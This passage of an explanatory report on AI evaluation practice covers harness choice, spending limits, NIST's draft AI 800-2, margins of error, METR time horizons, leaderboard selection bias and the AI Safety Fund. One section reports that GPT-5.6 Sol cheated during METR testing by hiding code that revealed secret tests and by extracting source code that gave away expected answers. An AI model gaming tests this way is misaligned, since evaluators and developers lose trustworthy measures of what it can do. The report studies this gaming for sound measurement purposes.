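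ARC Prize uses the Standard result for like-for-like comparisons because every model gets the same minimal interface, without features designed by its developer. Each model must itself select which information to retain. ARC Prize also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The Provider Adapter result measures how well a model performs with the memory features its developer built for it.

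Many news reports missed the distinction. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. When both models use that harness, Astra leads by about 55 points instead of 92.

OpenAI objects that a generic harness makes its models look less able than they are. It trains them to rely on retained reasoning, which ChatGPT and its coding product Codex both use. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in this result, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later supported it.

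The objection is convincing if the aim is to learn what ChatGPT customers get, but weaker as advice on comparing models. OpenAI recommends evaluations that use its preferred settings, but these are features of its own programming interface. Other developers have their own, so evaluators would have to decide how much work to put into adapting the harness to each model, and a difference in scores might reflect a difference in that work. Identical treatment isn't perfectly neutral either. A model that writes good notes loses less under the Standard harness than one that depends on its private reasoning, so the ranking partly reflects skill at taking notes.

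A tuned harness can also erase the ranking. The software project Strands Agents claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the project's harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. Strands Agents is reporting on its own product, and the two figures may not come from the same games. If the claim is correct, two models that are more than 30 points apart under the Standard harness are practically tied when each has a harness that suits it.

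A common harness is better for ranking models, provided that readers know what it leaves out. For judging danger, evaluators should use the best harness they can build or find for each model, because someone who wants to misuse the model will do the same. Overestimating a model may lead its developer to add unnecessary safeguards, but if evaluators underestimate it, the developer may release a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs.

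An evaluator who can afford to run both harnesses should publish both sets of results. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes results from the two harnesses and labels each one. For a tuned harness, the evaluator should also report who tuned it, how long that took, what it cost and which tasks they used. Tuning on the test tasks can produce a harness that works only for those tasks, so a separate practice set is better. The evaluator can also give every model the same tuning budget, which limits the advantage of a developer with a large staff.

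### What a spending limit leaves out

FrontierMath Erdős gives every model the same harness and one attempt at each problem. An attempt ends when the model submits a valid proof or disproof, spends $300 or reaches 72 hours. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models this way. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, spending $218 on one and $247 on the other. The other four models solved none.

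Even this limit was hard to apply. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the harness used those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's real prices were about twice as high, and attempts that seemed to stop at $300 had actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated every cost and excluded a third solution, which had cost $405, lowering the score from 4.4% to 2.9%. They couldn't correct for any effect of the budget display, which still showed about $140 left when Astra had really spent $300. The model might have paced itself differently if the display had been correct.

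A limit in dollars also makes the score depend on the developer's prices. If a developer halves its prices, the same model can do twice as much work for $300. A limit in tokens avoids this but doesn't account for price differences between models. An evaluator who stores the token counts can convert between tokens and dollars later, as Adamczewski and Bloom did.

Astra also made more attempts outside the benchmark run, often with larger budgets and a different agent setup. Across all attempts, it solved five problems. Epoch AI puts the total cost at more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run.

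| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every success on the three additional problems cost more than $300, so Astra would have missed all three under the official limit. Most attempts at them also failed, so solving them took repeated attempts. The success rates in the table add up to about 3.2, which suggests that a single attempt at each of the five problems with a larger budget would typically solve about three. This estimate is rough because the samples are small and the attempts didn't all use the same setup.

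Adamczewski and Bloom are right to keep the official score at 2 of 68, because only Astra received the extra attempts and nobody knows how many problems Claude Fable 5.1 would have solved with another $200,000. The five solutions still show that Astra can solve more than two. As with the harness, the stricter figure is better for ranking models, and the more generous one is better for judging how dangerous a model is.

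### NIST's draft practices

NIST released the first public draft of AI 800-2, its guide to automated benchmark evaluations, on 30 January 2026. The guide is voluntary, and NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff at organisations that build, use or test AI systems. It groups nine practices into three stages.

The first stage covers the purpose of the evaluation and the choice of benchmark. Evaluators should write down what they want to measure, how they will use the results, and whether each benchmark measures the ability directly or is only a proxy for it.

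In the second stage, evaluators design the test procedure, run it, track the results and look for bugs. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) lists four NIST principles for the design: comparability, external validity (how well the test reflects real use), cost control and performance optimisation (NIST's term for elicitation). These can conflict. For example, the Standard harness favours comparability over performance, and the $300 limit controls costs but misses some of what Astra can do. The settings to record include the harness, the limits on tokens, time and money, the number of trials per task and the agent's stopping conditions.

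The third stage is analysis and reporting. Evaluators should state how uncertain a score is, and NIST offers statistical models for this in a separate publication, AI 800-3. Evaluators should also limit their claims to what the benchmark covers and consider publishing results for individual tasks. NIST describes releasing transcripts, the full records of what a model did, as an emerging practice.

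The Princeton researchers want NIST to add reliability as a fifth design principle, which would change how evaluators run a test more than any other comment's proposal. They argue that an average score hides how a system fails. Suppose two agents each complete 70% of a set of tasks. One always fails on the same 30%, so a company can keep those tasks away from it. The other fails on different tasks each time, so the company can't rely on it for any of them. Evaluators would have to run the test more than once to tell the two agents apart.

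The researchers measure four aspects of reliability:

- consistency, or whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task;
- robustness, or whether it copes with reworded instructions, changed data formats and technical faults;
- predictability, or whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail;
- safety, or how much harm its failures cause.

Researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, running each task five times to measure consistency. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call the findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks. The study also doesn't include the newest models, so the gap between accuracy and reliability may have changed.

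The case for repeated runs is strong for companies that want an agent to work without supervision. Repeated runs matter less for judging misuse, where an attacker can often try again and needs only one success. They are also expensive. Five runs of FrontierMath Erdős at the full $300 per problem would cost up to $102,000 for each model. NIST could ask for repeated runs when evaluators make claims about reliability, and allow a single run for a rough ranking if evaluators disclose it.

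Other commenters wanted NIST to widen the guide's scope. The National Fair Housing Alliance and its co-signatories asked for tests of discrimination wherever AI systems affect areas such as housing, lending or employment. The Box Commons wanted NIST to treat unsafe behaviour as a separate subject and to explain when a changed model needs a new test. Most of these requests concern what a system tends to do, so they would add new kinds of evaluation without changing how capability tests work.

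The comment period ended on 31 March 2026, and NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still cited the initial draft in its guide. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), released in August, is a draft of a different document, AI 200-2, on how organisations can build assessments for their own needs. Evaluators who follow AI 800-2 should name the January draft in their reports, since the final text may differ.

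### What a failed test shows

If a model completes a task without cheating or having seen the answer, it can do the task. If it fails, the evaluator learns only that it didn't succeed under those conditions, since another harness, a larger budget or another attempt might have changed the result. A low score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, which better elicitation can only raise.

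Chance alone leaves a lot of room for doubt. Suppose that a model fails a task n times in a row, and that the attempts are independent. At 95% confidence, this rules out only success rates above

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After one failed attempt, the 95% upper confidence limit on a model's success rate is 95%. After five failures it is still 45%, and it falls to 5% only after 59. Astra completed no more than five attempts at any of the Erdős problems it didn't solve. The limit also accounts only for bad luck under the same conditions, not for a poor harness.

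The required answer format can also hold a model back. FrontierMath Erdős accepts only proofs written in Lean. Epoch AI gives the example of another Erdős problem, which an OpenAI model solved in an 18-page proof. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that the paper could cite. A model might find a correct proof of one of the 68 problems but run out of money while translating it into Lean.

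To claim that a model can't do something, an evaluator has to show that the elicitation was good enough. One common check is to raise the effort or the budget until the score stops improving. The Erdős results fail this check because Astra solved more problems when Adamczewski and Bloom spent more.

The ARC-AGI-3 results show that this check can mislead. Under the Standard harness, Astra's score rose by 21 points from low to medium effort, then by 16, 4.5 and 3.4 points. An evaluator who saw only those figures could reasonably have put Astra's limit at about 65%. Under the Provider Adapter harness, however, it scored 97% and above. A plateau is good evidence only if it appears under several harnesses that differ in important ways, such as how they handle memory and which tools they offer.

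Transcripts also show why a model failed. OpenAI discovered the memory problem by reading GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts at the games. If most failures come from lost information, refusals, broken tools or an exhausted budget, the evaluator has found the limits of the test. A claim that a model cannot do a task is more credible when the model had everything it needed, understood the task and still failed.

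The evaluator should also try the developer's recommended settings and check whether anyone else has got better results. If a hobbyist gets a higher score with a different harness, the official elicitation wasn't good enough. Good results on easier tasks of the same kind show that the harness works for that model.

Someone may still find a better elicitation method later. A developer that uses a test to decide on safeguards should therefore act at a score somewhat below the level it considers dangerous. The less work has gone into elicitation, the wider that margin needs to be.

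## Scoring the results and comparing models

After the runs, an evaluator has to turn the record of what each model did on each task into scores. Part of the difference between two scores comes from luck, and part comes from the evaluator's decisions about what counts as a success and which results to publish.

### The margin of error of one score

Suppose that model A answers 124 of 200 questions correctly, a score of 62%. Another 200 questions on the same subject would probably have produced a slightly different score. The standard error measures how large such differences typically are. If every answer is either right or wrong, it is

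SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For model A, √(0.62 × 0.38 / 200) is 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, in this case from about 55% to 69%.

An evaluator needs four times as many questions to halve the standard error. The best score on DualChem, about 67% on 600 questions, has a margin of 3.8 points either way. OSWorld 2.0 has only 108 tasks, so Claude Opus 4.8's 20.6% has a margin of 7.6 points. The formula for these margins is unreliable when a model solves almost nothing or almost everything. For GPT-6 Astra's 2 of 68 Erdős problems, it gives 2.9% plus or minus 4 points, a range that includes impossible negative success rates. An exact binomial calculation gives a range from 0.4% to 10%.

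The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misunderstands one passage may get several questions wrong, so the test provides less evidence than the number of questions suggests. When Miller grouped the questions by passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Similarly, evaluators who run every question five times should average the five results for each question before applying the formula, rather than count them as five separate questions.

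Repeated runs reduce the noise that comes from a model's inconsistency. In a hypothetical example from Miller, running each question twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Some evaluators try to remove the inconsistency by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. Miller advises against this because it can change the behaviour being measured. For example, a model that gets a true-or-false question right 60% of the time at the normal setting might get it right every time at temperature zero.

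Published margins of error are often too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too low.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

Model B answers 114 of the same 200 questions correctly, or 57%. If the evaluator treats the two scores as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is

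√(SE_A² + SE_B²) = √(3.4² + 3.5²) = 4.9 points

Model A's lead is then 5 ± 9.6 points at 95% confidence, so B could still be the better model. But this calculation doesn't account for both models having answered the same questions.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 98 | 26 |
| A wrong | 16 | 60 |

The models had the same result on 158 questions. On the other 42, A was right 26 times and B 16 times. The standard error of this paired difference is

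√(((26 + 16) / 200 − 0.05²) / 200) = 3.2 points

The lead is now 5 ± 6.3 points. The margin is smaller because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, and the paired comparison removes that shared variation. The interval still includes zero. With 800 questions and the same proportions, the lead would be 5 ± 3.2 points, which is enough to distinguish the two models.

A reader who has only two averages can't do the paired calculation, which needs results for each question. OpenAI reported that Astra led Claude Opus 5 by 2.4 points on OSWorld 2.0 with partial credit. Even on all 108 tasks, a lead of that size would be distinguishable from zero only if the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences were below about 13 points. It could easily be higher if the two agents fail at different steps.

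Test builders can work out how many questions they need before they write any. In a simplified form, Miller's formula is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

V is the variance of the paired differences and δ is the smallest gap the test should detect. The two constants set a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of size δ. With the figures for models A and B, the test needs about 650 questions to detect a gap of 5 points. With about 320, an observed gap of 5 points would just exceed the margin of error, but the test would detect a real gap of that size only half the time. For a gap of 3 points, Miller suggests about 1,000 questions under plausible assumptions. OSWorld 2.0 and FrontierMath Erdős are far smaller, so they can distinguish only models whose scores are far apart.

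Leaderboards make the problem worse because they compare many models at once. Thirty models form 435 pairs. If all the models were equally able and an evaluator tested every pair at the 5% level, about 22 would appear to differ by chance. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, tested six open models on 1,497 questions and concluded that claims about their ranking need paired comparisons and a correction for the number of comparisons. The necessary methods are old, and *evalci* (2026) introduces a Python library for comparing evaluation results that uses only statistical routines that have existed for decades.

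### Accuracy on this test and accuracy in general

All the margins above describe how well a score generalises to other questions of the same kind, but sometimes people care only about the questions in the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, published as NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, from generalised accuracy, which is its performance on the wider class of questions that the benchmark stands for.

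If models A and B each give the same answers every time an evaluator repeats the test, A's benchmark accuracy is 5 points higher with no margin of error, but its generalised accuracy may still be lower than B's. Benchmark accuracy is enough for a rule that sets a limit on a named test, though a company that wants to know how a model will do on its own questions needs generalised accuracy, which has a wider margin of error.

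According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the document, evaluators often don't say whether they mean benchmark accuracy or generalised accuracy. The simple standard error is valid for generalised accuracy, but it makes benchmark accuracy look less certain than it is.

Keller and colleagues also recommend a method called a generalised linear mixed model, or GLMM. Like item response theory, it estimates the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each question from the same answers. In its simplest form,

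log(p / (1 − p)) = θ − d

where p is the chance of a correct answer, θ is the model's ability and d is the question's difficulty. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. The evaluator knows neither quantity in advance, so the software finds the values that best explain all the answers together. It treats the difficulties as random draws from a common distribution, usually a bell curve.

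The researchers tried this on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the GLMM gave about the same estimates of generalised accuracy as simple averaging, but with narrower confidence intervals. It also showed that the chemistry questions were especially hard for the models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Questions with surprising difficulty estimates are worth checking for errors.

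The method can also distinguish between tests with the same average score. A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about small tables and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. The models were fairly consistent when they repeated a table question, but some of those questions were much harder than others. They were less consistent when they repeated a logic question. An evaluator who wants more precise scores should therefore add questions to the table test and repeat runs on the logic test.

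Narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions and can mislead if the questions' difficulties don't follow the chosen distribution. GLMMs offer some ways to check this. A harder problem is that neither method can make a set of questions representative. Experts choose questions that they find interesting or that a computer can grade, rather than drawing them at random from all possible chemistry questions. A confidence interval for generalised accuracy accounts for random variation in which questions are sampled, but not for bias in what the experts chose to write.

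### Combining benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index

Old benchmarks saturate and new ones replace them, so models from different years often have few tests in common. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index places them on one scale with an equation much like the GLMM's, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, a, is how sharply scores on the benchmark rise as models improve. Epoch collects the scores of many models on many benchmarks, then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best predict those scores.

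A constructed example shows how the equation can predict a model's score on a benchmark it never took. Let both slopes be 1. Model X scores 73% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one, so its capability is one unit above the first benchmark's difficulty and one unit below the second's. Model Y takes only the hard benchmark and scores 50%, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. Y is therefore one unit ahead of X, and the equation predicts that it would score 88% on the easy benchmark. Only X took both benchmarks, so without its scores the two could not be connected.

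The equation uses only the gap between capability and difficulty, so Epoch has to fix the numbers on the scale by convention. An index score of 150 means nothing on its own, and it doesn't represent twice the capability of a score of 75. The method also assumes that a single number can describe a model well enough, which is doubtful for a model that is excellent at coding and poor at biology. It assumes that each benchmark's difficulty stays the same, although contamination can make a test easier and corrections can change its difficulty. Differences between harnesses also affect the scores. Combining many benchmarks averages out some of these errors, but not those that push most of the scores in the same direction.

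Claims about the speed of progress call for caution, as do small differences in the index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports on a study by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. METR found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on Anthropic's version of the index. The interval excludes an unchanged rate. But the ratio is meaningful only if ten points near the top of the scale represent as much progress as ten points further down, and that depends on the choice of equation. With an equation that stretched the top of the scale, the same test scores would give a different ratio.

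### METR's time horizon

METR's scale replaces the estimated difficulty with something easier to understand, the time a skilled person needs for a task. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the scale works.

METR first pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the human time. If there is no reliable measurement, it uses an expert's estimate or a time from quality checks. It then runs the AI agent six times on each task, which adds up to more than a thousand runs, and reviews suspicious successes by hand. Finally it fits a curve for each model:

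P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the time horizon and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. For a hypothetical model with h = 4 hours and b = 0.7, the curve gives an 80% chance of success on 1-hour tasks and a 20% chance on 16-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is therefore only about an hour.

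The result measures task difficulty, though people often misread it as the length of time an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do. An agent's chance of success can also vary widely between tasks whose length matches its 50% horizon. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes, the model always solved about a third of the tasks close to that length, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

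The curve works well only if each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by about the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tests this assumption with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the systems, but the assumption held fairly well outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

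METR also treats the human times as exact, but some tasks had only a few successful attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, included this uncertainty, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical spread between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models equally cancels out of the trend.

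The choice of tasks can also change the trend. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models themselves had not changed. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131.

Critics also doubt that the tasks represent real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are contrived, that the human sample is small and biased, and that the results say almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers. METR accepts part of this, saying that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs and that agents do worse on messier tasks. Witkin's objection is strong against reading an 8-hour horizon as a day of a professional's work, but weaker against comparisons between models, because all of them attempt the same tasks.

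Estimating a time horizon also requires tasks that the best models fail, because otherwise the curve can't show where success begins to drop. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In February 2026, METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 already had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*).

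METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Such tasks are closer to research work, but people have to judge the answers, so evaluators also need to measure how often the judges agree.

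### How to count a run in which the model cheats

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much can depend on one scoring rule. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent harness. In some runs, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests, and in another task it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways.

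| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. Horizons have been doubling roughly every four months, so the choice of rule can shift the result by about a year and a half of progress. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

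Each rule for scoring runs in which the model cheated has a flaw. If cheating counts as failure, the score is too low whenever the model could have done the task honestly. If it counts as success, the score includes tasks the model may not have known how to solve. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. The excluded runs also weren't a random sample, since a model may be more likely to cheat when a task is too hard for it.

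The confidence intervals cover random variation in tasks and runs under one scoring rule, but not the uncertainty over which rule to use. Evaluators can get a better answer by closing the loophole and rerunning the affected tasks, though that takes time and the model may find another loophole. METR suspects that the prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats, so the rate of cheating may differ under another harness.

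METR still had to say whether the model was dangerous. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That was reasonable, but the conclusion didn't come from the time horizon.

When the choice of scoring rule greatly affects the result, an evaluator should fix the rule before the test, report the result under the alternatives, and say how many runs each one affects. The evaluator should do the same with the rules for scoring refusals, crashes and runs that exceed the time limit.

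### Reporting only the best result

Even a careful score can mislead if it is the best of many a developer obtained. The best-known dispute about this concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into ratings. The chance that one model beats another depends on the gap between their ratings, much as the chance of a correct answer in a GLMM depends on the gap between ability and difficulty.

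*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined data from about 2 million of these match-ups and found that some developers had tested many private versions of a model and then published only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Singh and colleagues argue that this inflates the ratings, because the highest-rated version is likely to have been lucky with its voters.

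The size of this effect is easy to work out for a simple case. Suppose that a developer tests ten equally able variants, each with a standard error of 3.4 points, the same as model A's on 200 questions. If their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the expected error of the best one is

1.54 × 3.4 = 5.2 points

The factor of 1.54 is the average of the highest of ten random draws from a standard bell curve. The factor is 0.56 for two variants and about 2.0 for 27. Taking the best of ten attempts thus adds about 5 points without any improvement in the model, which is as large as model A's lead over model B.

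The bias is usually smaller on a fixed benchmark. All ten variants answer the same questions, so an easy set raises all their scores, and the developer can't gain from that by picking the highest scorer. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the expected bias falls to 3.7 points. Chatbot Arena's variants face different prompts and voters, which makes their errors more independent.

To test the effect in practice, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who can submit many copies and keep the best rating benefits from that noise.

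LMArena has a better argument about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from private testing and reported it as about 100 rating points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 for 20 variants in another. LMArena objects that such figures depend on the spread between variants, which the researchers chose. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would raise a model's chance of beating an equal opponent from 50% to about 51.6%. New votes after release shrink the bias further.

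Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. They also disagree about whether the policy was secret. LMArena says it published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024 and that every developer could submit variants. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and think only some developers knew about the option.

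Developers can legitimately test several variants and release the best one, and some variants really are better. But publishing the score they used to choose it introduces bias. A fresh test of the chosen model removes this bias. LMArena planned to label a rating "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models at once. The calculation above shows that testing ten is enough to cause a noticeable bias. Singh and colleagues would go further by limiting the number of private variants and publishing every score.

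The same bias can appear without a leaderboard. OpenAI's figure for Astra on OSWorld 2.0 was the best result at any reasoning setting, so it was also selected from several scores. Choosing among harnesses or benchmarks can introduce the same bias. Readers can't correct for it unless they know how many results there were to choose from.

### What a published result should include

Besides the test conditions and the versions of the model and benchmark, a published result should include at least:

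- the score, the number of tasks, and the number of independent groups if some tasks are related;
- a standard error or confidence interval, the method behind it, and whether it applies to these tasks only or to the wider class;
- the rules for partial credit, refusals, technical failures and cheating, with the number of runs affected;
- for a claim that one model is better, the paired difference with its interval and the number of models compared;
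- the number of variants, settings and runs that the developer or evaluator tried, and how they chose the one they published.

Evaluators should also release the result for each task where they can. For sequestered tests, they can replace the questions with code numbers, so that others can make paired comparisons without seeing the test.

An evaluator could report most of this in a few lines. For the example above, they could write: "Model A answered 124 of 200 unrelated questions correctly (62%, with a standard error of 3.4 points as an estimate for questions of this type). On the same questions, it scored 5 points higher than model B, the only other model tested (paired 95% interval from −1.3 to 11.3 points). We tested one variant of each model, ran each variant once and counted refusals as wrong answers. There were three refusals, no technical failures and no signs of cheating."

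## What the AI Safety Fund set out to support and what it paid for

Good test tasks, thorough elicitation and careful scoring all cost money, and if only developers pay, they decide which tests exist. The founders of the Frontier Model Forum set up the AI Safety Fund so that researchers outside their companies could build some of those tests.

### Origins and stated aim

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI committed more than $10 million to the AI Safety Fund together with four philanthropic partners: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Frontier Model Forum announced this on 25 October 2023 in *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. Later lists name Schmidt Sciences instead of Schmidt himself. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*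 (2025) puts the total at $12 million. Neither document breaks the total down by donor, so they don't show how much came from the companies whose models the grantees would study.

Earlier in 2023 the companies had made voluntary commitments at the White House, including a promise to help outsiders find and report weaknesses in their systems. The Forum called the fund an important part of keeping that promise. The money would go mainly to new evaluations of dangerous capabilities and to techniques for red teaming, in which testers probe a model for harmful behaviour.

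The Meridian Institute, a US nonprofit, ran the fund at first. Its advisory committee was to include independent experts, experts from AI companies and people with grantmaking experience. Meridian said in *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) that it would draw on the expertise of the Forum's member companies. The companies therefore had input from the start, although an outside body administered the grants. In June 2025 Meridian announced it was closing, and the Forum began to manage the fund directly.

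The wording of the fund's aim has changed several times. The 2023 announcement referred to tools to test and evaluate the most capable models, without mentioning standardisation. By April 2024, the fund had adopted the Frontier Model Forum's own aim of "independent, standardized evaluations", according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. An early 2025 version of the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page gives the aim as "standardized, third-party evaluations of frontier AI capabilities".

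"Third-party" is a weaker term than "independent". It means only that the evaluator isn't the developer, whereas independence also depends on money, access and the right to publish. But the Frontier Model Forum seems to use the two terms interchangeably, so the change probably wasn't a retreat that followed its takeover of the fund. The Forum was already using "third-party" while Meridian ran the fund, went back to "independent" when it announced new grants in December 2025, and uses "third-party" again in the current version of its *AI Safety Fund* page.

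### From a grant to a shared measurement

The fund's statements imply a series of steps that lead from money to comparable results. Each one depends on an assumption.

| Step | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| The fund pays outside researchers to devise evaluations | They lack money more than they lack access or staff, and the fund can pick good proposals |
| The researchers build the evaluations | A short grant is enough, and the test is still useful when it is ready |
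| They publish them | Publication is safe and doesn't spoil the test |
| Developers and governments use them | They choose to, since the fund can't oblige anyone |
| The results are comparable | Everyone runs the same version under the same conditions |

If all five assumptions hold, developers and governments get a common set of tools that no single company made. The two rounds of grants provide some evidence on each assumption, mostly from one benchmark.

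### The first round

Meridian chose the first grantees by inviting researchers to apply. Awards began in April 2024, and the fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients, an average of about $333,000. The recipients worked on biosafety evaluations, methods for assessing dangerous capabilities, and ways to identify deceptive behaviour by AI. Work on deceptive behaviour concerns propensity more than capability, so even the first round went beyond capability evaluations.

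The Frontier Model Forum had said that the fund would announce the recipients on its website in July 2024. The Forum's progress update in August described the round but did not name any recipients, and the fund's next grantmaking update came in November. The Forum's annual report highlights two grantees, SecureBio and Nemesys Insights, a company that researches security threats.

SecureBio used its grant to develop the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which measures how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses. A typical question describes an experiment, often with a photograph or microscope image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The Frontier Model Forum reported in its June 2025 *Latest from the FMF* that the test had 322 questions and that safety teams, regulators and academic researchers could obtain them.

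SecureBio published the test with the Center for AI Safety. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts when both answered the same questions. DualChem has no human baseline of this kind.

Developers adopted the VCT quickly. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists it among the three benchmarks that appear most often in the biological risk sections of developers' model cards, the documents that accompany a new model. SecureBio reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited its evaluations in model cards or risk frameworks, though that claim covers all of its evaluations, not only the VCT. xAI has no seat on the Forum's board, so SecureBio's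 work has spread beyond the companies that direct the Forum.

The evidence of use by governments is weaker. SecureBio says that speakers referred to the VCT throughout a US House committee hearing on AI and biology, but this does not show that officials have run the test.

The Forum itself seems to have helped the VCT spread. TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, which tracks scores on the test, quotes Anthropic's description of the VCT in the Claude Opus 4.5 system card as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum". TakeoverBench chose the test for that reason, considering it closer to an agreed standard than the alternatives.

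### One benchmark in several versions

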